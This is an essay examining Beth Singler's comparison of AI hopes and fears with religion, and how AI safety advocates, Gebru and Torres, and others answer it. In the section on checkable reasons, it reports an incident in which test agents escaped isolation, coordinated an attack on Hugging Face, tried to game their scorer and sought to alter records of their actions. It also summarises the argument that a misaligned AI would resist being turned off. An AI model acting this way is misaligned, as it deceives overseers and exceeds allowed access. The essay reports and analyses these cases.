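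### "Criti-hype" and calls for a pause

In November 2024 Singler gave a keynote called "Human Says No" at *Dissent in a Digital Age* (2024), an Oxford conference on what digital technology means for churches and theologies with a tradition of dissent. She listed several forms of AI rejection in the full title, including religious narratives, "decels" (people who want to slow AI down), "pauses", "positive Ludditism" and "criti-hype". Criti-hype is criticism that warns about a technology while accepting its sellers' account of how powerful it is.

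We can't tell from the list in the keynote's title whether Singler thinks calls for a pause are criti-hype, though the answer would matter a good deal. Her publications include no version of the keynote, and she says in *ISSR Conversation, New Video* (2026) that she doesn't write scripts for her talks. She was announcing a video discussion of AI's challenges with Selmer Bringsjord, Philip Clayton and Marius Dorobantu, and in November 2026 she was still preparing her part of it for publication.

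Other writers have been more explicit. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* uses the term against the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and complains that the letter is spreading a "doomsday mood". In AI and Faith's *Review and Response for Religion and Artificial Intelligence by Dr. Beth Singler*, the reviewer says people treat AI as a religion and asks how much of the influence behind this merely keeps "the hype cycle" going. These are the views of UMBAU's writer and the reviewer, and should not be attributed to Singler.

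### Between Doomers and Boomers

In the 2025 talk, Singler places herself between the "Doomers", who warn of an AI apocalypse, and the "Boomers", who want to accelerate AI development, and says her position changes with the issue. On human knowledge, she says she "might be closer to the apocalypse fearing AI Doomers". She compares text from language models to bindweed, a climbing weed that strangles other plants. She fears that as people upload more of this text to the internet, it will crowd out human research and send human development into a "downward spiral".

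Singler shares the doomers' pessimism, but they mostly fear a machine too capable for people to control, while she fears unreliable machines that produce too much plausible text. One of her examples is "Professor Francis Albertson", an AI-generated theologian supposedly at Trinity College, Cambridge. She sent some of the professor's work, without the name, to theologians she knew there. They disliked it, and one wondered whether AI had helped to write it. Another example is Father Justin, a Catholic chatbot that recommended baptising babies in Gatorade.

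These cases show that chatbots can imitate authority badly. They don't show that human knowledge is declining, and the theologians weren't impressed. Singler worries about readers with less training, who might find such a text online without knowing where it came from. She doesn't report testing this with any such readers.

She was still critical of the Boomers in 2026. In Brickell's interview *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, she refers to the "worst excesses" of a technology culture that emphasises "acceleration to the nth degree". She also says that when people who discuss AI dismiss religion, they lose a chance to reflect on their own behaviour. They could accept this criticism of how they think about themselves without changing their forecasts.

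### Can an agnostic call it hype?

Someone who suspends judgment about superintelligence can still object to hype about it. If a company presents a scripted robot as an independent mind, its claim is false whatever AI becomes later. If a speaker treats a speculative forecast as certain, an agnostic can object to the certainty without denying the forecast, and should object just as much when someone is certain that superintelligence will never come. But an agnostic can't consistently call the expectation of superintelligence itself hype, because that implies AI will probably fall short of it.

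Singler mostly avoids this mistake, but in the 2023 chapter she calls AI a "mythological figure", which is hard to read as neutral. She also makes her own predictions. She told Cotter that automation would bring "big socio-economic changes" and that gig workers' labour was feeding the systems meant to replace them. In the 2023 chapter she warns that if people blindly trust what AI generates, the result will be an era "genuinely apocalyptic for information". By her own account of apocalyptic language, this prediction also follows a religious pattern, but readers would still have to judge it on the evidence.

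The word "AI" is part of the difficulty. Singler calls it "a very slippery term" in Reform's *In Bot we trust* (2024). She told Cotter about a friend who thought her car had AI because the doors unlocked as she approached with the keys. The same word covers Sophia, chatbots and a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, so a valid criticism of one can easily sound like a criticism of the others.

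Her evidence is strongest on rhetoric. The tweets, pictures, forum posts and conference conversations show directly how some people talk about AI, though the samples are small. (She told Cotter that "big scientists" had objected that she had spoken to about five people.) On present harms, she has first-hand material about the spiritual use of chatbots, but she didn't study wage records, electricity use or the contents of training data, which would be better evidence about labour, energy and authors' rights. Her fieldwork doesn't test what future AI will be able to do or whether people will be able to control it. That would require measuring AI systems and examining the arguments about controlling them.

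Her work could still affect how much people trust forecasters. If forecasters expected catastrophe mainly because they grew up with stories of the apocalypse, their agreement would be weaker evidence of danger. To show this, she would have to find that forecasters with the same technical knowledge but different religious upbringings give different estimates, and she has not made that comparison.

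## How AI safety advocates answer the comparison with religion

AI safety advocates, who work or campaign to prevent AI disasters, have seldom if ever answered Singler by name. They have often answered the general comparison with religion, and were doing so years before she began to study AI in 2016. Most want to rebut people who think the likeness makes the danger less credible. Singler doesn't claim that, so a reply can refute those people without addressing her argument.

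In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot argues that the AI apocalypse is no different from earlier predicted ones, and infers that policymakers can give the warnings less weight because they mainly reveal very old fears.

### Where the idea came from

The simplest reply is that Thelot commits the genetic fallacy, the error of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because experiments support it, regardless of how he thought of it.

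Moynihan, a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives this reply in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* while granting most of what Singler says about inheritance. He adds a parallel from medieval theology. Some Muslim and Christian theologians, including William of Ockham, objected that a fully rational universe would limit God's freedom. They came to imagine a being of unlimited power that nobody could predict or govern, and they distinguished everything God could do from what God actually does. Moynihan compares this distinction to the one between an unaligned AI and an aligned one, whose goals fit human interests. But he calls the risks from AI "very real" and points out that opponents of the climate movement call its scientists fanatics too.

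Moynihan draws on an older dispute about progress. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was Christian eschatology, the teaching about the final fate of humanity or the world, and was therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people came to believe in progress partly because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive, which left them free to see history as their own work. But Christianity had also taught them to expect an answer to what history is for, and they went on to demand one from progress. Moynihan suspects that people now do the same with existential risk, stretching a sound idea to meet an old need, for example by expecting aligned AI to bring history to a final, perfect state. He thinks he did some of this himself at the end of his 2020 book on human extinction.

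In that book he had distinguished extinction from a religious apocalypse, in which the moral order of the universe finally triumphs. Extinction would leave the universe without the only beings known to care about morality. Singler counts expectations of ruin as apocalypticism, so her term still covers the fear of extinction. But she also accepts Geraci's point that the biblical apocalypse was good news for the faithful, and human extinction would not be good news for anyone.

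The charge of genetic fallacy has a limit, because a fear people picked up only from their culture is weak evidence of danger. In her 2025 talk, Singler suggests that people pick up beliefs about AI this way when she says that we "absorb" accounts of AI's future power from images used to sell it as all-powerful. If she is right, that is a reason to discount public fear, but not arguments about how AI works, which anyone can examine whatever first prompted them.

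### Warnings from China

Singler traces the God in secular talk about AI mostly to Western European Protestantism, but that background doesn't seem to explain who fears AI, since such fears also appear in the official press of the Chinese Communist Party. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan knows of no stronger language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The post adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. *Superintelligence development* (China Daily, 2026), an article in China's main English-language newspaper,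 does call for slowing down, on the grounds that haste might lead humanity into an "irreversible and perilous situation".

Singler could answer that ideas spread from one country to another. *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Human Existential Risk and Frontier AI Research"; Yu, 2026), a column on the Chinese site Sina Finance, takes its definition of existential risk from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and its case for giving such risks priority from another Oxford institute. The Chinese Communist Party's doctrine also came from Europe, and Löwith thought that Marx's theory of history was a secular form of Christian hope.

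Singler may be right that the imagery formed in a Protestant culture, but that doesn't explain why editors in Beijing now find the warning worth printing. They may have been persuaded by the arguments or by the progress of AI, or they may think printing the warning is diplomatically useful. A few published texts can't show which, and they are weak evidence of what anyone in China privately believes.

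### Reasons that people can check

Safety advocates also object that the comparison is selective, because critics list heaven, hell and the end of days but leave out the reasons people give for being afraid. The rationalist writer Brennan summarises those reasons in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. When an ordinary program malfunctions, people turn it off and fix it. Many experts worry that developers will build extremely powerful AI without knowing how to make it do what they want. An AI with the wrong goals would not want people to turn it off, and might drive humanity extinct to prevent them from doing so. This argument doesn't depend on a god, judgment or afterlife, and a sceptic can dispute any step of it.

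Prophets can give reasons for their predictions, just as forecasters can. William Miller, whose followers were called Millerites, calculated the date of Jesus's return from the Book of Daniel. But his calculation could persuade only people who already believed that the book foretold the future, whereas anyone with access to AI systems can check some steps in the argument about AI risk.

In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how an automated scorer judged their work so that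 they could cheat. They also looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done. The incident supports one step of the argument, that AI systems may pursue a goal by means their developers never intended and try to conceal what they did. It doesn't show that a more capable AI would try to kill people, or that it would succeed.

That last step is much harder to test. MIRI's researchers believe that smarter-than-human AI will result in "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops it this decade (*The Problem*, 2024). The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who wrote *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), puts the chance that such AI kills everyone at about 50%. Nobody can safely run the experiment, and if the worst happened, nobody would be left to record the result. In this respect the forecast resembles a prophecy of the last day,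 but so does a forecast of the effects of all-out nuclear war, which governments rightly take seriously.

This reply is also relevant to Singler's view that people borrow from religion to picture what they have never seen, because people have less to imagine when they can observe an AI system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left each other messages, divided up the work and misunderstood how the scorer operated, none of which is god-like. But nobody has observed a superintelligence, so her explanation could still hold for the part of the story that frightens people most.

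### Do failed prophecies count against this one?

Some critics judge predictions of AI catastrophe by the record of similar predictions rather than by the reasons given for them. People have predicted the end of the present world many times, and it has not ended. This argument relies on a reference class, a group of similar past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. Forecasters call this the "outside view", while the "inside view" considers the details of the case itself.

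The outside view sometimes works very well. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes an experiment on Christmas shopping. People who planned in detail where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who were only asked when they would finish expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. They would have made better predictions by asking themselves when they had finished the previous year.

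Yudkowsky was replying to taw, a LessWrong member who had applied the same method to the Singularity, putting it in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil" and giving that class a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky answered that the method works for homework and shopping because there are many past cases, and they are as similar to the new case as they are to each other. He said there is no such set of past cases for self-improving AIs.

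Yudkowsky also argued that people can choose whichever reference class gives the answer they want, which he called "reference class tennis". The economist Robin Hanson had compared the coming of AI to earlier jumps in the rate of growth that came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and used them to predict an economy that would double in size every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and would expect an even greater break with the past. He preferred to reason about causes, even if that gave only vague predictions.

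Hanson objected in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had never tried to end the discussion. He thought the issue was how well grounded each side's concepts were. An outside view uses surface features whose value people already know, while an inside view depends on longer chains of inference. He asked for the track record of people who had reasoned with concepts like "intelligence" and "self-improving".

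This objection was strong in 2010, when there was almost nothing to observe, but it is weaker now. Yu cites a report that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its software. That is far from an AI that redesigns itself without help, but it gives the term "self-improving" some measurable meaning.

taw's figure of 0% has a further problem. Nobody can ever look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so anyone who counts such predictions will find that they all failed, however dangerous the world is. This doesn't excuse failed predictions of a perfected world, since people would be around to enjoy it. Nor is it enough to point out that farming and industry did create new worlds. taw was counting predictions, and few people predicted either.

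A religious tone could still be some evidence against a warning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of 200 warnings are true, and that 60% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones sound apocalyptic.

| | Sounds apocalyptic | Doesn't sound apocalyptic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| False warnings | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| All warnings | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Of the 150 warnings that sound apocalyptic, 60 are true, which is 40%. Someone who started at 50% should therefore lower their estimate to 40% when a warning sounds apocalyptic. That is a modest change, and a 40% chance of catastrophe would still be an emergency.

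The size of the change depends on the gap between 60% and 90%, and nobody has measured either rate. For warnings of extinction the gap may be small, because it is hard to say that everyone might die without sounding apocalyptic. If true and false warnings sounded apocalyptic equally often, the tone would not be evidence for or against a warning. Singler comes close to arguing from the record of failed prophecies when she compares people who fear AI with the Millerites, but she doesn't make that argument.

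### Gebru and Torres go further

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make much stronger claims than Singler. In 2023 they introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven futurist ideologies that they treat as one bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the 1990s, extropians were discussing mind uploading and life on other planets. Cosmists expect humans to merge with technology. Singularitarians believe that the Singularity is coming and that people should help it go well. Longtermists consider the far future a key moral priority.

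In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres calls the TESCREAL bundle a "secular religion" and links it to all the leading AI companies. Gebru and Torres also argue that it carries on the racist and ableist attitudes of eugenics. Torres grew up evangelical, took up transhumanism after losing that faith, and is now an "ardent apostate" from the movement. Torres believes any attempt to build the promised utopia will end in human extinction.

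Singler finds religious patterns in many of the same groups, but she doesn't accuse them of sharing one dangerous creed, and she leaves open whether their forecasts are true. Torres, by contrast, forecasts extinction, so anyone who dismissed Yudkowsky for sounding apocalyptic would have to dismiss Torres as well.

Another scholar of religion, Suzanne van Geuns, is closer to Singler. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, van Geuns criticises Torres for using "secular religion" to accuse people of only pretending to be secular. She calls the term "not a gotcha but a guidepost", a sign of where to look when people promise a new age. She also points out that eugenics was ordinary science in the early 20th century, so a connection with it is too common to discredit AI development in particular.

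Brennan grants that Gebru and Torres have noticed a real similarity. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections.

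Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held all of them. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan is also unimpressed by the charge that these beliefs are religious, since atheists have openly looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. Brennan thinks the disagreement over priorities is mostly about facts, because people who think AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

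Part of Brennan's argument also answers the comparison with Pascal's wager, which Singler made about Roko's Basilisk. Pascal's argument can work even if God is very unlikely to exist, because the stakes are infinite. Brennan says that people who worry about AI generally expect it well before 2100, and that hardly any of them have rearranged their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. Even if they are wrong about the odds, their concern doesn't rest on a tiny probability, as Pascal's argument can.

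Brennan is less fair about Torres's own politics. Brennan concedes that Torres may have put the point more strongly than intended, but ends the essay by accusing Torres of "a complete rejection of technological progress".

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL thesis is "highly polemical" and leaves out the many strands of AI's history that don't fit it. He also blamed Gebru and Torres for the lack of serious debate about it, saying they use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres replied that the idea is still new, that its use is growing, and that people have good reason to be upset about such a powerful and dangerous movement. Lazar's first criticism matters more, because the way Gebru and Torres behave online doesn't affect whether they are right, whereas a history that selects only the strands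 that fit can make almost any group look like a single movement.

The comparison also features in disputes over who is to blame for violence. In 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had cited Yudkowsky's influence and whose family said he had a history of mental illness. Andreessen responded that the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were responsible for their followers' violence, an accusation that Singler's work does not support. AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, and Yudkowsky insisted that only law can prevent extinction.

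Brennan doesn't deny that the community is full of apocalyptic talk, and is used to hearing it from friends in the San Francisco Bay Area, some of whom work at Anthropic while others think the company is part of the problem. Brennan has often been to parties where about "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct", and calls this a very weird social environment. Brennan also compares rationalists' dislike of Andreessen to the way Lutherans hate "a different kind of Lutheran". This account is good support for Singler's description because it comes from a member who rejects the stronger thesis. But it isn't evidence that the fear came from religion, since people who thought their friends were building something lethal would feel the same social tension wherever they got the idea.
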